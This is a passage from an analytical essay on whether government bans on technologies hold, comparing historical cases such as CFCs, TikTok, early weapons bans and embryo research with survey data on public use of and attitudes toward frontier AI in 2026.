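The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by a fifth from 1993 and by half from 1998. In 1990 the members decided to end almost all production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They could tighten the schedule partly because the original limits had led companies to invest in alternatives, and those companies would profit from stricter limits. Policy feedback, as Pierson describes it, usually helps to entrench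 an existing arrangement, but here it helped to make the restriction stricter.

The treaty limited the production and trade of CFCs but did not require anyone to give up a refrigerator that contained them. This grandfathering is probably one reason refrigerator owners never became a constituency against the treaty. When their old refrigerators wore out, they could buy new ones that kept food just as cold.

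Poorer countries objected for a different reason. Their people used few CFCs, but many hoped to own a refrigerator soon, and their governments did not want refrigerators to cost more because of damage that rich countries had mostly caused. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members also created a fund, financed by industrial countries, to pay the extra cost of switching. China and India joined only after that agreement. They had some CFC factories, but most of what they stood to lose was future growth, and much of the money therefore compensated prospective beneficiaries. This is more evidence against a simple version of premise 2, because people who only expected to benefit won payments that established users in rich countries did not get.

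The ban on CFCs has largely held. In the 2010s scientists detected a rise in emissions of one of the banned chemicals and traced much of it to eastern China, but emissions fell after the discovery became public. The illegal production behind the rise shows that some demand for CFCs remained after the treaty had ended almost all of the industry.

### TikTok

More than 170 million Americans used the short-video app TikTok when Congress passed a law against its Chinese ownership in April 2024. Officials feared that China's government could obtain users' personal data from the parent company, ByteDance, or covertly influence what users watched. The law gave ByteDance 270 days to give up control of the American service. If it did not, app stores and other companies would face large penalties for distributing or updating the app.

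The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified progress towards a sale. The new owners could not cooperate with ByteDance on the video recommendation algorithm or agree to share data with the company. TikTok argued that a sale on these terms was commercially impossible within 270 days, so the law amounted to a ban, and the government did not dispute this.

The company and a group of users sued, claiming that the law violated their right to free speech. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, decided on 17 January 2025, the Supreme Court agreed that an effective ban would burden the users' expression but upheld the law because the government had a good reason to protect their data. TikTok, like Napster, lost in court despite having a very large number of users.

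It may have mattered more to the president. The law took effect on 19 January, and the next day, his first back in office, Donald Trump ordered a 75-day delay in enforcing it, according to MTSU's *TikTok v. Garland*. Even a full 90-day extension would have ended on 19 April, but the app was still widely available in November 2025, according to Techdirt's *The TikTok ‘Ban’ Continues To Be One Of The Biggest Turds* (2025). By the definition of *hold*, the restriction failed for about a year, because companies openly distributed the app while the law was in force.

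TikTok signed an agreement in December 2025 to put its American operation into a new company, and completed the deal on 22 January 2026. The American software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the new company will retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it on Oracle's servers. TikTok's global business will still manage advertising and online shopping in the United States.

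In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that TikTok "functions independently of ByteDance", so an older law banning it from government devices no longer applied, according to MediaPost's *Federal Employees Can Download TikTok On Government Devices* (2026). The White House withdrew its ban on the app in a memo dated 11 August, China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026) reported.

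Critics doubt that the change was complete. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) argues that the security concerns conveniently disappeared once the president's friends had a controlling stake. ByteDance still owns a share and still has a role in advertising and shopping, so it is reasonable to ask whether the deal satisfies the law's ban on operational ties. But the law left that decision to the president.

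The law changed TikTok's ownership, but nobody had to stop using the app. It is hard to say how much its users influenced this outcome. A president who needed votes had a reason not to shut down an app that half the country used. The investors who wanted to buy it had a reason to prefer a delay, because an immediate ban would have destroyed much of its value. Either interest could explain the lack of enforcement, and the two probably reinforced each other.

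### What overcame the incumbents

Governments can overcome incumbents' opposition to a ban by reducing their losses through substitutes, a phase-out or compensation. They can also offer a larger bargain that other people value more, such as Romania's entry into the European Union. Such a bargain may leave incumbents' losses unchanged but bring in many more supporters.

The effect of the first three on a firm follows from Olson's reasoning. Suppose a ban would take away income that is worth *L* to the firm today. Let *r* be the share of that income that a substitute would replace, *T* the number of years before the ban takes effect, *i* the interest rate and *K* the compensation, valued today. If a campaign that costs *C* is sure to stop the ban, the firm gains by paying for it when

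L(1 − r) / (1 + i)^T − K > C.

The firm in the earlier example could prevent a loss of $200 million by spending $10 million on a campaign. At an interest rate of 10%, a ten-year phase-out reduces the present value of that loss to about $77 million, and a substitute that replaces 90% of the income reduces it to $20 million. Either measure alone still leaves the firm with a reason to fight. With both, the loss is only about $7.7 million, which is less than the campaign would cost.

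If the firm can earn more from the substitute than from the old product, *r* is greater than 1 and the firm profits from the ban even without compensation. DuPont was roughly in this position if it expected to sell its new chemicals to its rivals' customers. The formula omits the chance that a campaign will fail and the cost of developing the substitute, but it shows why several modest concessions may succeed where one does not.

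| Case | Substitute | Phase-out | Compensation | Larger bargain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, soya | Ordinary soya at higher cost | None | None | None | Ban abandoned |
| Romania, soya | Ordinary soya for growers, imports for livestock farmers | Less than a year's notice | None identified | EU membership | Ban held, with some illegal planting |
| CFCs | New chemicals | Years, with a longer period for poorer countries | Fund for poorer countries | None needed for DuPont | Ban largely held |
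| TikTok | The same app under new owners | 270 days, then a year without enforcement | ByteDance kept 19.9% | None in the law | Ownership changed, app continued |

A substitute has to be good enough for the people who must use it. Brazilian farmers could have gone back to ordinary soya, but it was more expensive to grow, and their competitors in Argentina had the cheaper kind. By contrast, buyers of refrigerators without CFCs hardly noticed the difference, and TikTok's users kept the same app.

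A phase-out works if incumbents use the time to prepare to switch, but they can also use it to try to get the law repealed. The Montreal schedule worked because companies could develop and sell new chemicals while they waited. The 270 days TikTok was given were too short for a sale, and the missed deadline gave the president an opportunity to postpone the restriction repeatedly.

Compensation works only if people believe they will receive it, as Rodrik pointed out. Poorer countries had some assurance, because they shared control of the fund with the donors and could have refused to cooperate if the money stopped. In Brazil, by contrast, the government gave up the ban partly because it feared that farmers would claim compensation if officials destroyed their crops.

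A larger bargain is harder to arrange because someone must have something valuable to offer and be willing to withhold it. The European Union could offer Romania membership or withhold it. Membership also made the ban hard to reverse, since a later Romanian government could not simply legalise the crop to please its farmers.

The evidence for each condition comes from only one or two cases. The Montreal Protocol combined substitutes, a phase-out and compensation, so it can't show how much each contributed. Romania is more informative about the larger bargain, because its growers had little warning and only a less profitable version of the crop to go back to, and the government still stopped them growing the more profitable one.

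## Technologies that nobody yet used, and what the cases show together

Governments restricted technologies that already benefited Romania's soya growers and the makers of CFCs. The remaining question is whether a ban is sure to hold when nobody gains from the technology yet. The oldest evidence comes from weapons, which governments have several times outlawed when they existed mainly on paper.

### Balloons and gas shells

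In 1899 delegates from 26 countries met at The Hague for a peace conference that Russia had proposed. They could not agree to limit their armies, but they issued declarations against some new weapons. One forbade armies to drop projectiles and explosives from balloons, and another forbade shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, and nobody had a working gas shell.

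*The Two Hague Conferences*, an early history of the negotiations, describes how a subcommittee first voted almost unanimously to ban bombing from balloons permanently. A week later Captain Crozier, an American delegate who had voted for the ban, proposed limiting it to five years. He argued that nobody could steer a balloon, so its bombs would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike, and armies would lose nothing by giving them up for now. But he thought a better aircraft might one day save lives by deciding a battle quickly, and the delegates had no experience that would let them rule this out. His argument relied on what Collingridge later called the prediction horn. Russia proposed a ten-year ban without success, and the conference agreed unanimously on five.

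The ban ran out on 4 September 1905, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. When governments met again at The Hague in 1907, delegates heard that a German airship had reached thirty miles an hour and that the French prime minister had flown around Paris in an airship. They voted 29 to 8 to renew the ban until the end of a third peace conference. France, Germany and Russia voted against it. Japan abstained, explaining that it saw little use in binding itself while other powers stayed free. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the new declaration. The third conference never met, so the declaration is still formally in force. An Italian pilot dropped bombs over Libya in 1911, and by 1918 all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

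France and Germany were ahead in building aircraft and expected to gain from them. Britain had refused to ratify the 1899 ban but supported its renewal, partly because it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. By 1907 Britain was defending existing practice, much as seed savers did in the dispute over sterile seeds. The 1899 declaration had also let governments keep building better airships for scouting and transport throughout the ban, and this work produced the machines that made bombing attractive.

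The declaration on gas had no expiry date. Alfred Mahan, an American naval captain, cast the only vote against it in the subcommittee. He pointed out that no gas shell was in practical use, so nobody could know whether it was crueller than other weapons. People had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, he said. He also thought it illogical to worry about gassing soldiers when navies were ready to sink a ship at night and drown four or five hundred men. Britain would not sign without unanimity, but it accepted the declaration in 1907.

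The political scientist Price (2013) explains in *The World's Red Line* that the delegates wanted the grand conference to produce some agreements and easily gave up a weapon that no one yet had. This is an almost pure case of premise 3, and the ban failed at its first serious test.

The ban failed within a year of the war's start. According to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, French troops fired tear gas grenades in August 1914, and German artillery fired shells filled with irritants that October and again in January 1915, all with little effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along a six-kilometre front and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Britain retaliated with the same method in September.

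Both sides had legal excuses. The declaration, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces in *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, covers only projectiles whose "sole object" is to spread such gases, and a cylinder is not a projectile. *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* reproduces a press report in which the German government also insisted that its opponents had used gas first. But the excuses soon made little difference, because artillery and mortars delivered most of the gas used in the war. France, Germany, Britain and the United States suffered an estimated 496,000 gas casualties in total.

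No firm or army benefited from gas before the war. Once the armies were stuck in trenches, a weapon that might break the line became extremely valuable to governments that already had large chemical industries. These prospective beneficiaries were the same governments that had promised not to use gas, so they could break the promise without lobbying anyone or winning a vote. This refutes the claim that a ban will hold if nobody yet benefits from the technology, at least for weapons in a major war.

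Gas also allows an unusual comparison, because governments banned it again once it had users. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, and 146 states had joined by April 2025, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025). It allowed members to make and store gas, and many reserved the right to retaliate with it. By then gas had defenders, including the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, which in 1926 called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". The United States did not join the protocol until 1975.

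Even so, the later ban held much better than the earlier one. Germany did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, largely because Hitler feared retaliation, and most armies that have had gas since then have not used it. The breaches, including Iraq's in the 1980s and the attack in Syria in 2013, were serious but rare. Price also attributes some of this success to the failed declaration of 1899. Because gas shells were already illegal, people argued about any use of gas, even against soldiers, whereas other weapons caused special outrage only when armies used them against civilians or the wounded.

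One early ban on a weapon has clearly done better. In 1995 governments outlawed lasers designed to blind people permanently, after almost a decade in which many had dismissed the idea as science fiction. The ICRC (2019) calls this one of the only successful bans of its kind. Manufacturers had begun to advertise two suitable lasers in 1995, and the United States had cancelled a research programme, so blinding lasers were not purely imaginary. But armies gave up very little, because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and they had plenty of other ways to disable soldiers.

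### The right to mine the Moon

The Moon Agreement, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1979, concerned an industry much further off than blinding lasers. No company could reach the Moon, let alone mine it. Article 11 calls the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and forbids anyone to claim ownership of minerals in the ground. Members also promise that, when mining is about to become feasible, they will set up an international system for sharing its benefits. The text does not expressly forbid mining before then, but critics argued that nobody would invest without knowing the terms.

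The most energetic critics in the United States belonged to the L5 Society, a group of a few thousand space enthusiasts founded in 1975. They wanted to build the orbiting colonies designed by the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who planned to make them largely from lunar material. The society hired a Washington lobbyist, Leigh Ratiner, who knew the subject from negotiations about mining the seabed, and its members wrote to and telephoned senators. Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the two leading members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, urged the State Department not to sign the agreement. President Carter's diplomats had helped to negotiate it, but neither his administration nor any later one has signed it.

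The L5 Society is the clearest example of a constituency made up only of prospective beneficiaries. Its members had no lunar income to protect, and most had little chance of living in space. By Olson's reasoning, they should have left the campaign to others, but the group was small, and its members cared intensely and probably enjoyed the campaign and one another's company.

The L5 Society's influence is easy to exaggerate. The Soviet Union, China, Japan and Britain also stayed out of the agreement, and none of them had an L5 Society. Governments that hoped to reach the Moon had enough reason not to promise to share what they found there. American mining companies were already fighting the phrase "common heritage" in the seabed negotiations, so firms in a related industry had an existing interest in defeating it.

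After Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024, the Moon Agreement had 17 members, none of which had landed a spacecraft on the Moon. In 2015 the United States passed a law letting its citizens own the resources they extract in space. The agreement meets the definition of *hold* because it is in force and nobody has opened a mine on the Moon. But it binds almost none of the countries that might try, so this is very little evidence of the restriction's strength.

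### Fourteen days

Researchers accepted a time limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory long before they could reach it. An American government ethics board suggested 14 days in 1979, and a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same in 1984. Britain made the limit law in 1990. At about 14 days the primitive streak appears, a band of cells that marks where the body's axis will form. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people think it isn't yet an individual. At least a dozen countries put the limit into law, and others adopted it in guidelines.

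Scientists could keep embryos alive in a dish for only about a week, so the limit did not stop any work they were then able to do. In 1985 a bill to end British research on embryos passed its main debate in the House of Commons by 238 votes to 66, though it later ran out of time. A firm limit helped to persuade Parliament that research would not go on indefinitely. Some of the scientists it restricted therefore defended it, because it protected the research they were already doing.

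In May 2016, teams at Cambridge and at the Rockefeller University in New York reported growing human embryos for 12 to 13 days. They stopped because of the limit. Scientists wanted to go further because the third and fourth weeks, when the body plan forms and the first organs begin to develop, are very hard to study in pregnant women. Proposals to revisit the rule appeared in the same month as the results. A few laboratories that previously had no stake in a longer limit now had a large one, as expected from premise 2.

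In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited experiments. It asked national academies, funders and regulators to discuss the matter with the public. Specialist committees could then consider individual proposals where the law and public opinion allowed it. The new guidelines did not change national laws.

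The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, supported the same limit in late 2024. Neither country's parliament had changed its law by the end of 2025.

So for at least nine years after competent scientists had a reason to break the limit, none did so openly. They had a lot to lose, since a British embryologist needs a licence, and researchers elsewhere need grants, journals and the approval of ethics committees. Substitutes also reduced the pressure to break it. Chinese teams grew monkey embryos to about 20 days in 2019, and since 2023 several laboratories have used stem cells to make structures that resemble an embryo of about two weeks. Many countries' embryo laws do not cover these structures.

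This case is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated technologies because the same profession worked under the same rule before and after it began to restrict their work. Researchers started pressing for change once they could gain from it, but for years they won only a change in voluntary guidelines.

### Cooling the planet

In these cases the restricted technology was worth little, or was not yet practical, when the restriction began. Solar geoengineering, by contrast, is thought to be very valuable. It means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, usually with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by reducing global warming, at a cost of $1–10 billion a year. The countries that would gain most have not tried it, and climate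 scientists and campaigners have largely prevented research.

In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small studies. They had used nearly the same wording for sterile seeds ten years earlier. British scientists cancelled a balloon test in 2012. In 2021 a Harvard team suspended a flight planned for northern Sweden after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. The flight would have tested equipment and released no particles. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

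AI Impacts points out that opponents cite a lack of evidence on safety, which is partly a result of opposition to research. The scientific community also had unusual power over the subject while the field was small. The number of papers rose more than twentyfold in the two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing the subject.

Perhaps no one pressed for geoengineering because no one could collect the benefits. AI Impacts treats this as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation. Cooler weather reaches everyone whether they pay or not, so a company can't charge for it. That explains why firms didn't pursue it, but not why governments didn't. Under the condition from Olson's theory, *sL* > *C*, a country gains by acting alone if its share *s* of the avoided damage *L* exceeds the cost *C*. A country that received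 2% of a $1 trillion annual benefit would gain $20 billion a year, more than even the high cost estimate of $10 billion. On these figures, India or the United States could fund geoengineering alone and still come out ahead.

So governments have held back for reasons besides the difficulty of collecting the benefits. The benefits are uncertain, the particles might change rainfall in other countries, and neighbours could blame any drought on whoever released them. AI Impacts adds that warming is not yet very damaging and that the particles would act within months or years, so waiting is not unreasonable. But this better explains why nobody has used geoengineering on a large scale than why small experiments did not go ahead.

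AI Impacts studied two other valuable technologies. Safety rules raised the cost of building American nuclear plants about tenfold, and engineers learned less about building them cheaply because fewer were built. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. In both cases, much of the gain would have gone to the public as better health, and little to the electricity and drug companies. People also blame regulators when something they approve goes wrong, but not when they prevent something good. Existing users weaken this bias because they notice when someone takes a product away. Even so, Germany had an established nuclear industry and closed its last reactors in 2023.

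Some companies now hope to make money from geoengineering. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits". In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would ban such experiments. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particles and hopes to sell the technology to governments. A patented particle and a government contract would let it collect part of the benefit, which companies had no way to do before.

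Opponents moved quickly as well. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Some supporters of these laws believe that the white trails behind aircraft come from a secret spraying programme. That is false, but it matters politically because they think a hypothetical technology is already harming them.

### The cases side by side

In the table, firms, users and researchers are those who already gained when governments adopted or debated the restriction.

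| Restriction | Firms | Users | Researchers | Prospective beneficiaries | Defenders of existing practice | Substitutes | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning, 1990 onwards | None with a working method | None | None | Some infertile and bereaved couples | None | IVF, donated eggs and sperm | Yes |
| Research cloning, US bills, 1998–2007 | Very few | None | A few | Patients, biotechnology companies | None | Reprogrammed cells, from 2007 | Congress passed no ban |
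| Sterile seeds, 2000 | None selling | None | Patent holders | Seed companies | Farmers who save seed | Hybrids, patents, contracts | Yes |
| Engineered soya, Brazil, 1998 | Monsanto, still unpaid | A few, then millions of hectares | Few | Other growers | Exporters to Europe | Ordinary soya, at higher cost | No |
| Engineered soya, Romania, 2007 | Seed companies | Growers of two thirds of the crop | Few | Few | None identified | Ordinary soya, imports | Yes, with some illegal planting |
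| CFCs, 1987 | 18 main producers | Most households in rich countries | Industrial chemists | Future buyers in poorer countries | None | New chemicals | Largely |
| TikTok, 2024 | ByteDance | Over 170 million | None | Investors hoping to buy it | None identified | Same app, new owners | Not for a year, then a change of owner |
| Cap on Uber, New York, 2015 | Uber | Passengers, drivers | None | Future drivers | Taxi owners | Taxis | The mayor dropped it |
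| Nuclear power, Germany, 2011 | Plant owners | Electricity customers | Nuclear engineers | Few | None identified | Other power stations | Yes |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | None | None | Military balloonists | Armies | British navy, by 1907 | Artillery | Until it expired |
| Gas shells, 1899 | None | None | Very few | Armies | None | Explosive shells | No |
| Use of gas in war, 1925 | Chemical companies | Armies | Military chemists | Armies in later wars | None | Explosive shells | Mostly, with serious breaches |
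| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Makers of two models | None | A US programme, cancelled that year | Armies | None | Other weapons | Yes |
| Mining the Moon, 1979 | None | None | None | Space enthusiasts, future miners | None | Minerals on Earth | In force, but few relevant countries joined |
| Embryos beyond 14 days, 1984 onwards | None | None | None until 2016 | Patients, embryologists | None | Animal embryos, stem-cell models | Yes |
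| Solar geoengineering, 2010 onwards | None until 2022 | None | A small field | Countries suffering from heat | People who rely on present rainfall | Cutting emissions | Largely; one company made small releases |

The cloning bills and the cap on Uber never became law. Of the other fourteen restrictions, eight came before anyone depended on the technology, and five of those have held, counting the Moon Agreement as a failure. Brazil's ban came just as farmers began planting the soya, and it failed. Of the five restrictions on technologies with established users, four held or mostly held. A naive count therefore makes late bans look more reliable than early ones, contrary to the modest version of premise 3.

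That count is unreliable. The late bans include the Montreal Protocol and Romania's soya ban because they are well-known exceptions, while people rarely write about the many late bans that governments considered but never passed. Adding one famous failure, America's prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s, would bring the two groups almost level. Some early bans are famous because people who favour restricting a new technology like to cite them.

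Most of the early bans that held have never been seriously tested. Cloning a child is still very dangerous, and nobody has shown that sterile seeds work well enough to sell. Bombing from the air, using poison gas and growing embryos beyond two weeks did become attractive to people who could do them, and only the embryo limit survived. It applied to researchers who needed government approval to work at all, while the other two restrictions applied to governments that were preparing for war or fighting one.

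### Selection and the value of the technology

An association between missing incumbents and successful bans could arise even if incumbents made no difference. Suppose that a ban on a technology of little value holds 90% of the time and a ban on a valuable one 30% of the time, whether or not anyone already uses it. Suppose also that 80% of early bans concern technologies of little value, because people soon adopt the valuable ones, while only 20% of late bans do. Then

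P(holds, given an early ban) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

P(holds, given a late ban) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Early bans look almost twice as successful, even though incumbents have no effect by construction. Blinding lasers probably had little value, and the same may be true of reproductive cloning.

Forgetting has the opposite effect, making early bans look weaker than they are. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas observes that people remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control, while technologies that nobody built become footnotes. In the example, 78 of every 100 early bans hold. If historians remember all 22 failures but only half of the successes, they will know of 39 successes among 61 bans, or 64%. Nobody knows whether this effect is larger or smaller than the effect of low value.

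Hindsight adds to the problem by making an abandoned technology look doomed from the start, as Maas also notes. Estimates of a technology's value are therefore least reliable for the abandoned technologies that matter most here. One can't simply correct for low value, because abandoning a technology is part of why people think it had little value.

Maas lists many cases of restraint unrelated to any ban. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, so restraint is possible even when the potential gain is enormous, although many of those governments had an alliance with a nuclear power as a substitute. In England, by contrast, people neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. An investor who has built nothing can respond to legal doubt by putting his money elsewhere,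 with no customers to complain. The owner of a working sawmill would have had strong reason to find out what the law said. The sawmill case is probably the best historical support for a modest version of premise 2, but a single case from so long ago is weak evidence.

According to Maas, the features that make it easier for developers to abandon a technology on their own include a long development period with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, control of the whole line of work by a single institution, and public aversion. A project without intermediate sales depends on its sponsor's continued funding and has no customers who would object if it stopped. An institution that controls all the work can end it without needing others to agree.

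The bombing ban was harder to sustain because airships had profitable uses before they could bomb accurately. They were useful for scouting and transport, so governments kept paying for better ones. Embryo culture was also useful at every stage, since fertility clinics benefit from knowing more about an embryo's first week. The limit on embryos survived anyway, which suggests that a firm limit can hold even when the permitted work is profitable, at least where the people who would break it need a licence. For AI, Maas thinks the features that favoured restraint are absent or weaker.

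## Who depends on frontier AI in 2026

No technology that governments banned early had nearly as many users as AI has now. Premise 4, that many people already gain from frontier AI, is plainly true by headcount. But beneficiaries can save a technology from a ban only if they act, so it makes sense to measure dependence and political action separately. In 2026, hundreds of millions of people use AI regularly but have done little to defend it, while a few companies and investors have spent heavily on politics, on both sides of the argument over regulation. Opponents of new data centres won nearly every local vote in November.

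### How much people use it

OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had passed a billion active users and that its models reached more than two million businesses, CTV News reported. On 2 November Adam Fry, who leads its consumer products, said ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sacra, an investor research site. These are the company's own worldwide counts, and the weekly figure includes both people who ask one question and people who work with the chatbot all day.

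The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults from its nationally representative panel on 17–23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, although Pew worded the question differently then. 24% used them daily and 4% almost constantly. Among people with jobs, 38% used them for work.

Researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August and got higher figures. According to their report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, 27% used AI every day, and 44% of employed adults used it for work. The questions partly explain the difference, since many people have tried a tool they don't use now. The sample probably matters too, because the researchers recruited people through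 an online market-research company instead of drawing them at random, and people who answer online surveys are likely to be comfortable with new software.

In the same survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires AI. These users have the most to lose from a ban on today's systems, which would disrupt their work and force their employers to reorganise it. Most other users seem to get a smaller, practical benefit. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, but only 8% said they made them happier.

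### What heavy users think

If premise 2 applied to users, the people who use AI most should be the least willing to restrict it. Three surveys from 2026 compare heavy users with others. Johns Hopkins University ran one in the spring, and Rutgers ran another in July. Morning Consult ran the third, an online poll of 1,501 adults, on 27–30 May for the Washington AI Network, a forum for government and industry. The network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) singles out the 18% who used AI several times a day.

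| Survey | Question | Heaviest users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | Feel positive about AI | 80% of skilled daily users | 24% of people who had barely tried it |
| Washington AI Network | Whose judgment on regulating AI they trust more | AI chief executives 44%, Congress 34% | All adults: AI chief executives 26%, Congress 34% |
| Washington AI Network | Support a local data centre | About two thirds | 34% of all adults |
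| Rutgers | Worried about AI | 48% of daily users | 50% of all adults |

Heavy users like AI more and trust its makers more, but they are about as worried as everyone else. In the Johns Hopkins survey, daily users also wanted regulation.

The 44% to 34% lead is uncertain because it comes from 18% of the 1,501 respondents, or about 270 people. The margin of error on a lead in a group that small is roughly ten points, as large as the lead. The poll's sponsor, the Washington AI Network, also has ties to the industry. It released the poll on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Build American AI, which the newsletter Citation Needed lists as an affiliate of the largest political spending network on the industry's side. These ties don't show that Morning Consult asked unfair questions, but they gave the Network an interest in which answers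 it publicised.

A bigger problem for all three surveys is that people choose whether to use AI heavily, and those who already like it may be more likely to do so. Suppose 30 of every 100 people like AI, 70 don't, and nobody changes their mind. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second start using it daily, there are 15 + 7 = 22 daily users, of whom 15 (68%) like AI. Among the other 78 people, only 15 (19%) do. Self-selection alone would then produce a gap of 49 points, almost as wide as the one Johns Hopkins found.

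Changes over time are more informative, and they don't suggest that using AI has made people like it more. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose by 22 points in the Rutgers surveys. Overall confidence in AI barely changed and stood at 46%, while the share who said they were angry about it rose from 19% to 30%. Adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI, but in Pew's survey they were also the most likely to expect it to harm society (48%). Using AI could still have made people a little friendlier to it while news about jobs or data centres had the opposite effect.

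### What the public wants

In the Rutgers survey, 59% of American adults said AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose strict regulation. In Pew's survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar figures of 64% and 8% from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September.

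CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. People who value the tools they have and are in no hurry for better ones would answer roughly this way.

Opinion elsewhere is similar. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the Swedish political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of made-up regulations and chose one from each. They chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that prioritized innovation.

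Support for regulation did not differ significantly by occupation and was higher among people who knew more about AI. But respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety by a smaller margin than others. These respondents probably gain the most from AI at work, so the result fits a weak form of premise 2, in which gaining from a technology makes people less cautious about it but doesn't turn them against regulation.

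However, answering a poll takes little effort, and few of these people have campaigned for regulation either. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, so voters who want stricter rules may not know whom to vote for.

### When users lost a service

Italian users were the first to lose access to a chatbot because of a regulator. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked the service there. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. They report that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.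 Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the order blocking ChatGPT disproportionate, but there was little organised protest. OpenAI settled the matter directly with the regulator and restored the service on 28 April 2023, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the company training models on their data. In the meantime, users could get round the block much more easily than they could campaign against it. Brazil's soya growers had also weakened a ban by individually ignoring it before they had to lobby anyone.

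The only prominent campaign by chatbot users was against a company. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warm manner, with GPT-5. Users protested online, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers the old model back. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February, because only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Protesters collected thousands of signatures and posted the slogan "keep4o" across social media, but this time OpenAI retired the model as planned.

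These campaigners were a small group with intense feelings, the kind of group that can organise by Olson's reasoning. They also behaved much like the mug owners in the endowment experiments, since a newer model did not make up for the one they had lost. In Pew's survey, taken days after the retirement, 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship, so many people might feel this way. But most users moved to the new model without complaint, evidently because they wanted a good chatbot more than a particular one. A limit on future models probably wouldn't provoke a similar campaign, because nobody is attached to a model that doesn't exist yet.

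AI companies could try to mobilise their users as Uber did in New York. A company with a billion users could show them all a petition in an afternoon. But some Uber and Lyft passengers seem to have used the companies' petitions to ask for safety rules, and AI users already tell pollsters they want strict regulation. Such a campaign might defeat a ban on chatbots, but probably not a safety law that left them available.

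### Companies and their investors

The companies that train frontier models depend on them in a way that few users do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That was more than 17 times the combined annual revenue rate of Anthropic and OpenAI in July, which Benjamin Todd (2026) estimates at about $100 billion in *AI wasn't overhyped*.

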